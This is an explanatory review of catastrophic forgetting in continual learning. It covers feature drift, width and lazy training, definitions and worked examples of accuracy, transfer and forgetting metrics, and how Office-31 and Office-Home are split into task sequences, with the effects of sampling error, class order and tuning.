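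The pattern also held in a version with a single output layer, where the labels were broad CIFAR-100 groups whose members changed between tasks. "Aquatic mammals", for example, could mean dolphins in the first task and whales in the second. In Masip and colleagues' transformer, however, features in two earlier layers grew stronger as training went on. Features near the output degraded in both studies, but early layers may not stay stable in every architecture.

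Some of the drift came from the new output layer, which started with random weights and so sent poorly directed gradients into the backbone. When Ramasesh and colleagues trained only this layer for up to five passes before training the whole network, the network forgot less and learned the second task about as well.

Two results on task similarity seemed to contradict each other at first. A network trained to separate two kinds of object forgot less when its second task also used objects than when the second task used animals. But when the first task included both animals and objects, a second task with two animals lowered accuracy more on the old animal classes than on the old object classes.

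Ramasesh and colleagues explain this by how similar the network's features are for the two tasks. Forgetting is worst when the similarity is intermediate. With frozen features, a training step on a new image can change an old image's scores only if their feature vectors overlap, as in the formula for $\Delta z_A$ above. Very dissimilar tasks therefore interfere little, and so do very similar tasks, because they share features but also need similar outputs.

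Training a network only on objects does not push it to represent animals very differently, so animals fall in this middle range of similarity. A network trained on both represents them more differently. To test the effect of similarity, the researchers mixed the images and labels of the two tasks in varying proportions, creating second tasks that ranged in similarity to the first. Forgetting peaked at intermediate mixtures.

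### How much the features learn, and whether width helps

Ramasesh and colleagues were surprised that widening their networks, to up to about ten times as many weights, hardly changed forgetting. Later studies had conflicting results on whether width helps. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) attribute the conflict to how much the features change during training.

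Dividing the network's output by a number, $\gamma_0$, controls how much its features change during training. When $\gamma_0$ is small, tiny changes in the features produce large changes in the output, so the network can learn a task while its features barely change. This is called lazy training. At $\gamma_0 = 1$, the features change substantially, which is called rich training.

The main experiment used a small ResNet on five two-class CIFAR-10 tasks, with five passes per task and a separate output layer for each. Forgetting was measured as the share of a task's best accuracy that the network later lost. This share stayed low up to a $\gamma_0$ of roughly 0.1 and then rose steeply, and the amount of feature change followed a similar curve. At every width, final average accuracy was highest when $\gamma_0$ was about 0.1. At lower values the network learned each task less well, and at higher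 values the extra forgetting outweighed the better learning. When the network trained on all ten classes together, more feature learning always helped.

Wider networks forgot less only in the lazy range. With the default settings of the software library PyTorch, widening a network also makes its training lazier, so width appears to reduce forgetting. When Graldi and colleagues kept the amount of feature learning constant at $\gamma_0 = 1$, the benefit disappeared. Longer training also moved the features further, which increased forgetting and reduced the advantage of width. This may explain the result of Ramasesh and colleagues, who trained for 30 passes per task.

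The steep rise near 0.1 may partly reflect the experimental setup. The learning rate grew with the square of $\gamma_0$, and Graldi and colleagues suggest that it may have become too high in the rich range. The best $\gamma_0$ also depends on the tasks. With five tasks of 40 classes each from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the best value was 1, and beyond a certain point more feature learning reduced forgetting. The first task was varied enough to teach features that later tasks could reuse, much as pretraining does.

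*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) explores a more general hypothesis, that forgetting is caused at least partly by poor features and is not an unavoidable result of training on a sequence of tasks with gradient descent.

### New classes and new kinds of image

The bias towards recent classes depends on which labels appear in the training data. When each task brings new classes, the old ones are absent or rare, and their scores fall. When the tasks move from photographs of mugs and pens to clip art of the same objects, both classes keep their share of the training images. The average gradient on each class's score then reaches zero once the network's mean predicted probability for that class matches its share.

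Forgetting in such a domain stream must have another cause. Lesort and colleagues point out that new images of a class can make the output layer lose features that were important for earlier images. For example, shading may help identify a photographed mug but not a flat drawing of one. They expect less forgetting here than with new classes, because the network trains on all the classes together and can adjust their weights jointly.

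The backbone can still drift considerably. Lanzillotta and colleagues measured forgetting in the features separately, by training a new output layer on them, and found similar levels in domain-incremental and class-incremental sequences. However, their domain-incremental tasks reused the same labels for entirely different CIFAR-100 classes. This is a much bigger change than replacing photographs of mugs with drawings of mugs, so their result probably overstates how much the backbone drifts when only the image style changes.

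In one study, pretrained networks showed negligible forgetting in their features, even with very little replay. So when class-incremental training starts from a pretrained network and uses some replay, most of the lost accuracy probably comes from the output layer.

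## Average accuracy over learned tasks and the measures derived from the same table

Accuracy falls down a column of the accuracy table when later training harms either the output layer or the backbone. Papers usually condense the table into a few numbers. The most common, final average accuracy, combines how well a model learned its tasks with how much it later forgot. Separating the two requires other measures from the same table.

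The examples below use this table of made-up accuracies for three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.90 | | | 0.90 |
| After training on task 2 | 0.60 | 0.88 | | 0.74 |
| After training on task 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

### Averages over the rows and the diagonal

The average accuracy after task $t$ is the mean of row $t$:

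$$A_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} a(t,j)$$

With $T$ tasks in total, the final average accuracy is $A_T$, which is 0.67 here. It measures how often the finished model is right on a test that draws equally on every task. Computing it takes only one round of testing, at the end of training.

Average incremental accuracy is the mean of the row averages:

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t = \frac{0.90+0.74+0.67}{3} = 0.77$$

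This measure also reflects how the model performed during training, but it weights the tasks unevenly. Task 1 makes up all of the first row and part of every other row, so it carries 61% of the weight here, compared with 28% for task 2 and 11% for task 3. With ten tasks, the first has 29% of the weight and the last has 1%.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* that average incremental accuracy usually follows the same trend as the final average. The results in *From Generic to Dedicated* (Wu, Wang and Lin, 2026) mostly support this. The paper compared 11 methods on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with one pass through the data and a memory of 2,000 old images. When the methods trained with AdamW, a widely used variant of gradient descent, the best two methods and the worst were the same by both measures. The rankings differed more in between,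 where the method SCR ranked tenth by final average and sixth by average incremental accuracy. SCR also forgot the most, which would explain why it did relatively better earlier in the sequence.

Learning accuracy is the mean of the diagonal:

$$LA = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a(j,j) = \frac{0.90+0.88+0.86}{3} = 0.88$$

Recent papers that report it alongside the final average include *TypiCore* (2026) and *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026).

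### Backward transfer and forgetting

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced backward transfer, the mean change in accuracy on the earlier tasks between learning them and the end of the sequence:

$$BWT = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\bigl(a(T,j)-a(j,j)\bigr) = \frac{-0.45-0.18}{2} = -0.315$$

On average, the model lost 31.5 percentage points of accuracy on each old task. The sum leaves out the last task because no training followed it. A positive value would mean that later training had improved accuracy on the old tasks.

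Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, proposed comparing the final accuracy with the best past accuracy instead:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Bigl(\max_{l<T} a(l,j)-a(T,j)\Bigr)$$

In the example, accuracy on each old task was highest just after training on it, so $F$ is 0.315, the same as backward transfer with the sign reversed. The two measures differ when accuracy on a task rises further before it falls. Chaudhry and colleagues give the case of a task whose accuracy goes from 0.7 to 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.5. Backward transfer is the change from the first accuracy to the last, a loss of 0.2, while $F$ is the drop from the highest accuracy to the last, a loss of 0.3.

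As *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) points out, $F$ is never smaller than $-BWT$, because the best past accuracy is at least as high as the accuracy just after learning. The same task can show both positive backward transfer and forgetting. If its accuracy goes from 0.70 to 0.80 and ends at 0.75, backward transfer is +0.05 and forgetting is also 0.05. When accuracy merely fluctuates by a point or two between rows, the best past value is usually above the final one, so $F$ is positive even without any lasting loss.

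Both measures are in percentage points, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.45 counts the same as a fall from 0.50 to 0.05, although the first leaves half of the original accuracy and the second a tenth. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) therefore also reports relative forgetting, which divides each loss by the accuracy just after learning. In the worked table, relative forgetting is 50% for task 1 and 20% for task 2.

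### How learning and forgetting add up to the average

The final accuracy on a task is its accuracy just after learning plus whatever change followed. Adding this up over all tasks gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^{T} a(T,j) = \sum_{j=1}^{T} a(j,j) + \sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\bigl(a(T,j)-a(j,j)\bigr)$$

The last sum stops at $T-1$ because the change for the last task is zero. The left side is $T \cdot A_T$, and the two sums on the right are $T \cdot LA$ and $(T-1) \cdot BWT$. Dividing by $T$ gives

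$$A_T = LA + \frac{T-1}{T}\,BWT$$

In the example, $0.88 + \frac{2}{3}\times(-0.315) = 0.88 - 0.21 = 0.67$.

Many combinations of learning and forgetting therefore produce the same average. Suppose another model reaches only 0.67 on each task and never loses any of it:

| | Model from the table | Model that forgets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy on tasks 1, 2 and 3 | 0.45, 0.70, 0.86 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 |
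| Learning accuracy | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Backward transfer | −0.315 | 0 |
| Final average accuracy | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato recommend choosing the model with higher backward and forward transfer when two models have similar average accuracy. By the identity, though, if two models have the same average accuracy, the one with higher backward transfer must have learned its tasks less well. Here, the rule would pick the model that forgets nothing. That choice makes sense if the old tasks matter most or many more tasks are to come, since the other model will probably keep losing accuracy on its old tasks. It makes less sense for someone who mostly needs the newest task, on which the other model is 19 points better.

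Chaudhry and colleagues write that average accuracy provides no information about forgetting. This is slightly too strong, because a high average limits how much the model can have forgotten. No accuracy exceeds 1, so the identity implies

$$-BWT \le \frac{T}{T-1}\,(1-A_T)$$

and the same limit holds for $F$. With ten tasks and a final average of 0.95, the mean loss on old tasks is at most 5.6 percentage points. At an average of 0.67 over three tasks, the limit is 49.5 points, which rules out very little. So a high average is evidence against severe forgetting, but a low one is not evidence for it.

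Backward transfer is just as ambiguous on its own. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) warns that, on very long sequences, a value near zero can come from a model that has stopped changing. In one of its experiments on handwritten digits, a model had backward transfer near zero and accuracy close to chance. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) defines stability as $1+BWT$ and combines it with a measure of plasticity in a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either part is low. This score penalises a model that has stopped learning, but again does not show which part is weak.

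### Measuring the ability to learn new tasks

A learning accuracy of 0.88 may be poor for easy tasks and excellent for hard ones. Chaudhry and colleagues' measure of intransigence, the inability to learn new tasks, supplies a standard of comparison:

$$I_k = a^*_k - a(k,k)$$

Here $a^*_k$ is the accuracy on task $k$ of a reference model trained on the data of tasks 1 to $k$ together. Suppose the reference models score 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 on the three tasks. Intransigence is then 0, 0.03 and 0.06, so the model falls further behind the reference models with each task, even though its diagonal hardly drops. The mean intransigence is 0.03, which is the average reference accuracy of 0.91 minus the learning accuracy of 0.88.

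In a class-incremental test, intransigence can be negative even if earlier tasks did not help with the new one, although Chaudhry and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that they did. A naively fine-tuned model is biased towards recent classes, which helps it on images of the newest task, where the reference model will sometimes choose an old class. The fine-tuned model can therefore beat the reference model on task $k$. The same bias raises learning accuracy.

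Forward transfer, also from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, measures whether earlier tasks help with a task before the model has trained on it:

$$FWT = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\bigl(a(j-1,j)-b_j\bigr)$$

The baseline $b_j$ is the network's accuracy on task $j$ with its initial random weights. The formula uses the cells just above the diagonal, which are blank in the worked table. Suppose the three tasks share the same ten labels, so the model can attempt a task before training on it, and the missing cells are $a(1,2)=0.30$, $a(1,3)=0.25$ and $a(2,3)=0.35$. With a baseline of 0.10, forward transfer is $(0.20+0.25)/2 = 0.225$.

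Forward transfer is of little use as a measure when each task brings new classes. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* notes that it stays near zero in class-incremental learning from scratch, because the model has no outputs for classes it hasn't seen.

### Whether the average favours remembering or learning

Kim and colleagues object that average accuracy gives much more weight to retention than to learning the current task, because $T-1$ of its $T$ terms belong to earlier tasks. The current task does count for little. In a sequence of ten tasks, failing to learn the last one at all lowers the final average by at most 10 points, about as much as losing 11 points on each of the other nine.

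However, every earlier task was once the current one, and a model can retain only what it has learned. According to the identity, one more point of learning accuracy raises the final average by a full point if backward transfer stays the same, while one more point of backward transfer raises it by only $(T-1)/T$ of a point. A model that learns the first task perfectly and nothing afterwards has perfect retention, but it scores only $1/T$ if it gets every image of the later classes wrong. The average therefore doesn't favour retention over learning in general, though it gives little weight to the newest task.

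Conversely, a method can have the highest final average accuracy by learning well, even if it forgets a lot. In Wu and colleagues' comparison with AdamW, MOSE had the highest final average, 46.95%, but lost 37.20% of its best accuracy on the average task. COPE had a final average of 33.55% and lost only 12.07%.

MOSE was nevertheless 13 points more accurate at the end. If each method lost the same share on every task, MOSE's best accuracies averaged roughly 75% and COPE's roughly 38%, so COPE had much less to forget. MOSE is the better choice for a user who wants to classify images from all ten tasks.

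Forgetting did not consistently go with a high average either. The two methods with the highest averages forgot more than the mean of the 11, but the two with the lowest averages forgot the most. Across the 11 methods, the correlation between final average and relative forgetting is about 0.02, so a method's average accuracy gave almost no indication of how much it forgot.

### Scores from sequences of different length

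Suppose a model classifies every image of the last task correctly and every image of the earlier tasks wrongly. Its final average is

$$A_T = \frac{1+0+\dots+0}{T} = \frac{1}{T}$$

which is 50% for two tasks, 20% for five and 10% for ten. Forgetting is equally complete in each case. This value serves as a rough floor for class-incremental sequences, although a model that also makes mistakes on the last task can score below it.

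Some methods do score near this floor. *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Mahmoodi, Moghadam and colleagues, 2025) reports results for online elastic weight consolidation, a version of the weight-protecting method that failed on class-incremental digits. It scored 19.49% on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks and 7.58% on TinyImageNet split into ten. Since $1/T$ is 20% in the first case and 10% in the second, both scores are consistent with almost total forgetting.

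The same happened when Kim and colleagues naively fine-tuned language models on text-classification tasks. Final average accuracy was 11.07% over five sequences of 5 to 15 tasks, and the mean of $1/T$ for those sequences is 13.2%. Backward transfer was −87.79 points.

The floor is higher in a task-incremental test, where the model can guess among the task's own classes. If guessing is right with probability $c$, a model that is perfect on the last task and guesses on the others scores

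$$\frac{1+(T-1)\,c}{T}$$

For five tasks of two classes each, total forgetting gives an average accuracy of 60%. Online elastic weight consolidation scored 68.29% on CIFAR-10 in this setting, only about 8 points higher.

The final average accuracy depends on the number of tasks, even if mean learning accuracy and mean forgetting stay the same. With a learning accuracy of 0.88 and backward transfer of −0.315, the final average is 0.72 for two tasks, 0.67 for three and 0.60 for ten, because old tasks make up a larger share of the total. Longer class-incremental sequences often also contain more classes, which makes the final test harder and requires a separate correction.

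When a model forgets little, the number of tasks matters much less. *STABLE* (2026) divided the classes of ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, into 10 or 100 tasks. Final average accuracy was 75.74% with 10 tasks and 73.12% with 100. A model that completely forgot every task but the last would have scored about 10% and 1%.

### Averaging by task, by image or by class

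The formula for $A_T$ gives every task the same weight, regardless of how many classes or test images it has. One can also pool all the test images and count the share of correct answers, or compute the accuracy on each class and average those. Suppose the tasks of the worked example have these sizes, with the images of each task spread evenly over its classes:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
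| Final accuracy | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Classes | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Test images | 100 | 100 | 800 |

The average by task is still 0.67. The average by image is $(45+70+688)/1000 = 0.80$, because most of the images belong to the task the model learned last. The average by class is $(10\times0.45+5\times0.70+5\times0.86)/20 = 0.62$, because half of the classes belong to the task the model forgot most.

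The three averages agree when every task has the same number of classes and every class has the same number of test images, as in the usual ten-task split of CIFAR-100. They can differ a lot in another common design, which Mahmoodi and colleagues also describe, where the first task has 50 classes and each of the next five has 10. A model that learns the first task perfectly and nothing afterwards scores 17% by task but 50% by class or by image. Readers can't interpret a score on this kind of sequence unless the paper states its weighting.

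*Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) weights each task by its number of classes. Mei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ProTPS*, measure accuracy on all the classes seen so far. Their new dataset, Marine112, has photographs of 112 marine species from six years, and some species are far more common than others. If the test set is similarly uneven, pooling its images lets the common species dominate the score. Pooling is appropriate for measuring how well the model labels a typical batch of photographs, but averaging accuracy by class better shows whether it still recognises the rare species.

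### One name for several formulas

Díaz-Rodríguez, Lomonaco and colleagues (2018), in *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting*, kept the names of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's three measures but changed the formulas. They wanted accuracy and backward transfer to cover the whole sequence instead of only its end, and they dropped the baseline from forward transfer so that it could not be negative. Both sets of definitions are still in use, along with newer ones. On the worked table, with the same three values above the diagonal, they give these results:

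| Name | Formula in words | Used by | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mean of the last row | Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | Mean of all cells on and below the diagonal | Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues | 0.73 |
| Backward transfer | Mean change on old tasks at the end | Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | −0.315 |
| Backward transfer | Mean change on old tasks over all later rows | Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues | −0.31 |
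| Forward transfer | Cells just above the diagonal, minus the untrained network's accuracy | Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | 0.225 |
| Forward transfer | Mean of all cells above the diagonal | Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues | 0.30 |
| Forward transfer | Diagonal cells, minus the cells just above them | Kim and colleagues | 0.545 |

The definition of forward transfer varies the most. *FreeMOCA* (2026) uses the mean of all cells above the diagonal. This version subtracts no baseline, so a model that only guesses still scores above zero. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues used it to test five training strategies on CIFAR-100, split into tasks of ten classes. All five scored exactly 0.10, which is what guessing among ten classes would produce.

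Kim and colleagues' version measures how much a model gains by training on a task, and they say that this differs from transfer to an unseen task. *ARROW* (2026) compares a model trained on the sequence with one trained on each task alone. Mei and colleagues train a model on ImageNet images and then on CIFAR-100, and subtract from its accuracy the accuracy of a model trained only on CIFAR-100.

Definitions of forgetting differ mainly in which past accuracies count. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) follows Chaudhry and colleagues in leaving out the final row, so forgetting is negative when a task ends above its previous best. Wu and colleagues include the final row, so their value can't fall below zero. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* replaces negative values with zero. Mahmoodi and colleagues describe their measure as using the best accuracy at any earlier step, but their formula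 stops at the step where the model learned the task. For a task that goes from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the formula would give 0.2 instead of the 0.3 that matches their description.

Papers use different names for the same measure. Some call the final average "last accuracy", and Wu and colleagues call average incremental accuracy "averaged anytime accuracy". A paper that prints its full accuracy table avoids most of this confusion, because readers can compute whichever version they need, except for measures taken during training.

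## How Office-31 and Office-Home are divided into task sequences

Researchers made Office-31 and Office-Home to test whether a classifier trained on one kind of image also works on another. Neither dataset is divided into tasks, so an experimenter studying forgetting has to assign the classes to tasks, order the tasks, and choose the source and target domains. These choices can change the final average accuracy considerably, even with the same method.

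### The images

Office-31, from 2010, has 31 classes of office objects in three domains: Amazon product pictures, DSLR photographs and webcam photographs. Lao and colleagues give the total as 4,652 images, but the domain counts usually quoted (2,817 for Amazon, 795 for webcam and 498 for DSLR) add up to 4,110. By those counts, the DSLR domain has about 16 images per class.

Office-Home, from 2017, has 65 classes and about 15,500 images in four domains: artistic images, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs. The artistic domain has about 2,400 images, and each of the others has about 4,400.

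Some classes overlap. Office-31 has both "phone" and "mobile phone", and a picture of a desktop computer may well show a monitor and a keyboard, which are separate classes. Office-Home also has separate classes for "computer", "monitor" and "keyboard". Each image has only one label, so a sensible answer can count as an error.

### Dividing the classes

Lao and colleagues divide Office-31 into five tasks, taking the classes in alphabetical order:

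| Task | Classes |
|---|---|
| 1 | back pack, bike, bike helmet, bookcase, bottle, calculator |
| 2 | desk chair, desk lamp, desktop computer, file cabinet, headphones, keyboard |
| 3 | laptop computer, letter tray, mobile phone, monitor, mouse, mug |
| 4 | paper notebook, pen, phone, printer, projector, punchers |
| 5 | ring binder, ruler, scissors, speaker, stapler, tape dispenser, trash can |

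All five tasks use the same source domain and the same target domain. Three domains give six ordered source-target pairs, and so six sequences. Alphabetical order puts "mobile phone" in task 3 and "phone" in task 4, so accuracy on mobile phones can fall after task 4 simply because a nearly synonymous label has become available.

Office-Home is divided into 13 tasks of five classes each, with 12 sequences in total. The first task contains drill, exit sign, bottle, glasses and computer, and the fifth contains Post-it notes, mug, webcam, desk lamp and telephone. These classes are not grouped alphabetically or by any obvious theme.

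Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prototype-Guided Continual Adaptation for Class-Incremental Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use larger tasks of ten classes each, three from Office-31 and six from Office-Home. They leave out one Office-31 class, trash can, and five Office-Home classes: table, knives, oven, refrigerator and marker.

The Office-Home classes are in the same order that Lao and colleagues used, although the paper describes the order as random. Each ten-class task joins two consecutive five-class tasks from the earlier paper, and the five omitted classes are that paper's thirteenth task. Both papers presumably took the order from the same list of labels, so their results do not show what happens under different class orders.

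Leaving out classes also makes scores harder to compare with those from the full datasets. If a model has 70% accuracy on the 60 Office-Home classes in the sequence, its average over all 65 could range from 64.6% to 72.3%, depending on its accuracy on the other five.

A bigger difference between the two designs is what the model can still train on. In Lao and colleagues' design, the model loses access to a task's source images when the next task begins. Lin and colleagues keep the labelled source images of every class available throughout, and only the unlabelled target images arrive ten classes at a time. Their model can keep training on labelled source images of mugs while it adapts to target images of lamps. This makes their design a milder test of forgetting, although the model can still forget what mugs look like in the target domain.

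Keeping all the source classes also means the model has to work out which of them occur in the current target images. Lin and colleagues' method, ProCA, sums the probabilities that a source-trained model gives each class over all the target images and keeps the classes with high totals. In the third task from DSLR to webcam, it missed the rulers and wrongly included trash cans, one of the classes that never appear as a target.

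In *Cross-Domain Attribute Alignment with CLIP*, Mi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) still use this division for both Office datasets and add a larger dataset, Mini-DomainNet. It has 126 classes in four domains: clip art, paintings, real-world images and sketches. They take 120 of the classes in alphabetical order and split them into six tasks of 20.

The table compares these divisions with the usual one for CIFAR-100:

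| Dataset | Used by | Tasks | Classes per task | Classes left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | Lao and colleagues | 5 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 0 |
| Office-31 | Lin and colleagues, Mi and colleagues | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Office-Home | Lao and colleagues | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Office-Home | Lin and colleagues, Mi and colleagues | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Mini-DomainNet | Mi and colleagues | 6 | 20 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Common design | 10 | 10 | 0 |

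CIFAR-100 has only one domain, and all its training images are labeled, so a low score on a task the model has just learned can't come from a change in image style. It also has a standard test set with 100 images per class.

### Sequences that change the domain

Lao and colleagues also built sequences in which the classes stay the same and the target domain changes. One Office-Home domain supplies labelled images of all 65 classes, and the other three follow one at a time as unlabelled targets, ordered from easy to hard or from hard to easy. They ranked the domains by how accurately a model classifies each one as a target, averaged over the possible sources. Real-world photographs were easiest, followed by product pictures, artistic images and clip art. With artistic images as the source, for example, the easy-to-hard sequence is real-world photographs, product pictures, clip art. Four sources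 and two orders give eight sequences.

In these experiments, the researchers deliberately create the worst case of forgetting by training the final classifier from scratch for each new target domain. The classifier keeps nothing from earlier domains unless replay restores it. The results therefore measure how well their replay method rebuilds lost knowledge, but not how much a classifier would forget if it continued training.

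A third design changes classes and domains together. Each task keeps its classes from the first division, but has its own randomly chosen source and target. The Office-31 sequence is:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | DSLR | Amazon | Webcam | DSLR | Webcam |
| Target | Amazon | Webcam | DSLR | Webcam | Amazon |

Each column of the accuracy table still uses one set of test images, so a fall within a column remains meaningful. Columns are harder to compare with each other, because lower accuracy on task 1 than on task 3 could be due to task 1's age, its classes or its Amazon pictures. The paper gives only one mixed sequence per dataset, so these explanations can't be separated. The average also weights the domains unevenly. In the Office-Home version, clip art and real-world photographs are each the target in four of the 13 tasks, product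 pictures in three and artistic images in two.

### Testing on the images used for adaptation

The Office experiments differ from most experiments on forgetting, in which the model never trains on its test images. Lao and colleagues adapt their model to unlabelled target images and then score it on the same images, which they call both the "query set" and the "test set". They describe no held-out target images, and neither do Lin and colleagues, who note that the datasets lack standard training and validation splits.

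Without the true labels, the model can't memorise them, but it can still fit these particular images. Both methods align the images' features with those of the source domain, and ProCA also trains on labels it predicts for the images. The resulting score suits someone who wants to label a fixed collection of photographs. Accuracy on new photographs from the same domain could be lower, and neither paper measures the difference.

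Replay makes this problem worse. ProCA stores ten target images per class and trains on them again in later tasks. In the DSLR domain, ten images are more than half of an average class. If the test includes the stored images, the model's accuracy on early classes is measured largely on images it has kept training on.

### Sampling error in small tasks

A task with few test images gives an imprecise estimate of accuracy on new images. If the model's true accuracy is $a$ and the $n$ test images are an independent random sample, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

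$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With 100 images and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15 / 100}$, or about 3.6 percentage points. Repeated samples of that size would usually give accuracies between 78% and 92%.

This is a realistic case, since six classes of DSLR photographs come to about 96 images. Tasks in other domains are larger:

| Task | Approximate test images | Standard error at 85% |
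|---|---|---|
| Office-31, six DSLR classes | 96 | 3.6 points |
| Office-31, six webcam classes | 154 | 2.9 points |
| Office-31, six Amazon classes | 545 | 1.5 points |
| Office-Home, five artistic classes | 187 | 2.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, ten classes | 1,000 | 1.1 points |

Averaging over all five DSLR tasks reduces the error to about 1.6 points, so a one-point difference between two methods is still uncertain.

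Measured forgetting also has a sampling error, even though the model is tested on the same images before and after later training. Suppose that, out of 100 test images, the model now misclassifies ten it used to get right and correctly classifies five it used to get wrong. Its accuracy has fallen by five percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.8 points. On new images of the same classes, the true loss could be close to zero or around twelve points.

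Lao and colleagues ran each Office-31 experiment three times, and the standard deviations for their own method were between 0.4 and 3.1 points. All three runs used the same images, so these figures reflect chance differences in training but not the error that comes from having so few images.

### How much the class order matters

Repeated runs also don't measure the effect of class order if every run uses the same order. There are about $6 \times 10^{18}$ ways to divide the Office-31 classes into a sequence of four tasks of six classes followed by one of seven, and about $8 \times 10^{63}$ ways to divide the Office-Home classes into a sequence of 13 tasks of five. Lao et al. and Lin et al. each report results for one division per dataset.

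Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Lie of the Average*, measured the effect of order on a problem small enough to test completely. They took the first six classes of CIFAR-100 and divided them into three tasks of two. This can be done in

$$\frac{6!}{2!\,2!\,2!} = 90$$

ways, and they trained each method on all 90. They compared the lowest and highest final average accuracy with what a typical paper would have found from three random orders:

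| Method | Range over all 90 orders | Range over three random orders |
|---|---|---|
| L2P | 71.83–92.50% | 83.83–87.33% |
| RanPAC | 98.50–98.83% | 98.67–98.83% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 12.50–39.00% | 26.17–27.50% |
| DER | 16.83–45.50% | 24.17–34.17% |

L2P and RanPAC both start from a pretrained backbone, so pretraining alone does not make a method insensitive to order. L2P learns prompts for a frozen backbone, while RanPAC compares images with class averages. Elastic weight consolidation and DER, which adds new parts to the network for new classes, start without pretraining. Elastic weight consolidation has the better worst case over the three random orders, but DER has the better worst case over all 90.

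Part of the contrast in the table arises because 90 results will almost always span a wider range than three. The standard deviation is a fairer guide. Lai and colleagues found that the results roughly follow a normal distribution. If so, L2P's range of 20.7 points implies a standard deviation of about 4 points between orders, and the average of three random orders would typically be off by about 2.4 points. Three orders therefore give an imprecise average. The paper calls such averages biased, but random samples of orders give the right mean on average.

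Lai and colleagues also studied what makes a task order easy. For most methods, accuracy was higher when successive tasks contained similar classes, such as apples in one task and pears in the next, than when similar classes shared a task and the next task was very different. They attribute the difference to the larger weight changes that a very different task requires. The result is a little surprising, since a model that never trains on apples and pears together might confuse them.

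They recommend testing one order that should be easy, one that should be hard and one chosen at random. They find the first two by using the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to compare the class names. For L2P, these three orders gave a range of 72.83% to 92.00%, close to the true range.

The effect is probably smaller on the Office sequences than in this experiment, because each of the six classes here made up a sixth of the final test. Lai and colleagues also compared the two ways of choosing orders on full datasets, including CIFAR-100. The chosen orders gave a wider range than random ones in nearly all cases, even for stable methods such as RanPAC.

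### How much the number of tasks matters

Dividing the same classes into more tasks leaves the final test unchanged but adds switches between tasks, at which the model can forget. The experiments in *STABLE*, which train only small matrices added to a frozen pretrained backbone, show that how much accuracy the model loses as a result depends heavily on the method. The paper's own method lost little accuracy when the 200 classes of ImageNet-R were split into 100 tasks instead of ten.

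This method is an optimizer, a rule for turning gradients into weight updates. It limits how far the weights move from their values at the end of the previous task. When they move too far, it pulls them back more strongly, and it relaxes the pull once they return. The paper compares this with three older protections trained with Adam, a standard optimizer:

| Protection | Final average, 10 tasks | Final average, 100 tasks |
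|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation, with Adam | 59.95% | 0.62% |
| Learning without Forgetting, with Adam | 71.74% | 0.44% |
| Replay with a memory of 2,000, with Adam | 73.55% | 62.94% |
| The STABLE optimizer alone | 75.74% | 73.12% |

Random guessing among 200 classes would score 0.5%, so two of the methods did no better than chance on the long sequence. One of them, the distillation method Learning without Forgetting, scored within two points of replay with ten tasks but more than 60 points below it with 100. A good result on the three or five tasks of an Office-31 sequence is therefore weak evidence that a method would do well on a much longer one.

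A longer task sequence can end with higher accuracy than a shorter one. Lin and colleagues varied the number of classes per task when adapting from Caltech-256 photographs to ImageNet. Final accuracy was 83.1% with ten new classes per task, which gave the longest sequence, and between 79.3% and 80.6% with 15, 20, 30 or 40. Labelled source images of every class stayed available throughout, which probably made the extra switches between tasks less harmful. They also kept the other settings at the values used for ten-class tasks, which may have favoured the longest sequence.

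### Tuning on the reported sequence

Researchers must choose settings for the methods they use on these sequences, such as how strongly to align the two domains. If they try several values and keep the one with the best final accuracy, the reported score will tend to be too high, because that value may have scored best partly by chance.

Mi and colleagues' loss function has three weights. They fixed one and tried 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 for each of the other two, measuring final accuracy on Office-Home. The best pair was 25 and 20, which they used for the paper's main Office-Home results and for Mini-DomainNet. For Office-31, they used 3 and 6.

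They report that accuracy was generally insensitive to these weights, which limits the possible benefit. But even a small benefit could matter, because the method's average lead over its closest competitor on Office-31 was 0.3 points. If all 25 combinations were equally good and their measured scores varied independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best would look about 0.6 points better than it really was.

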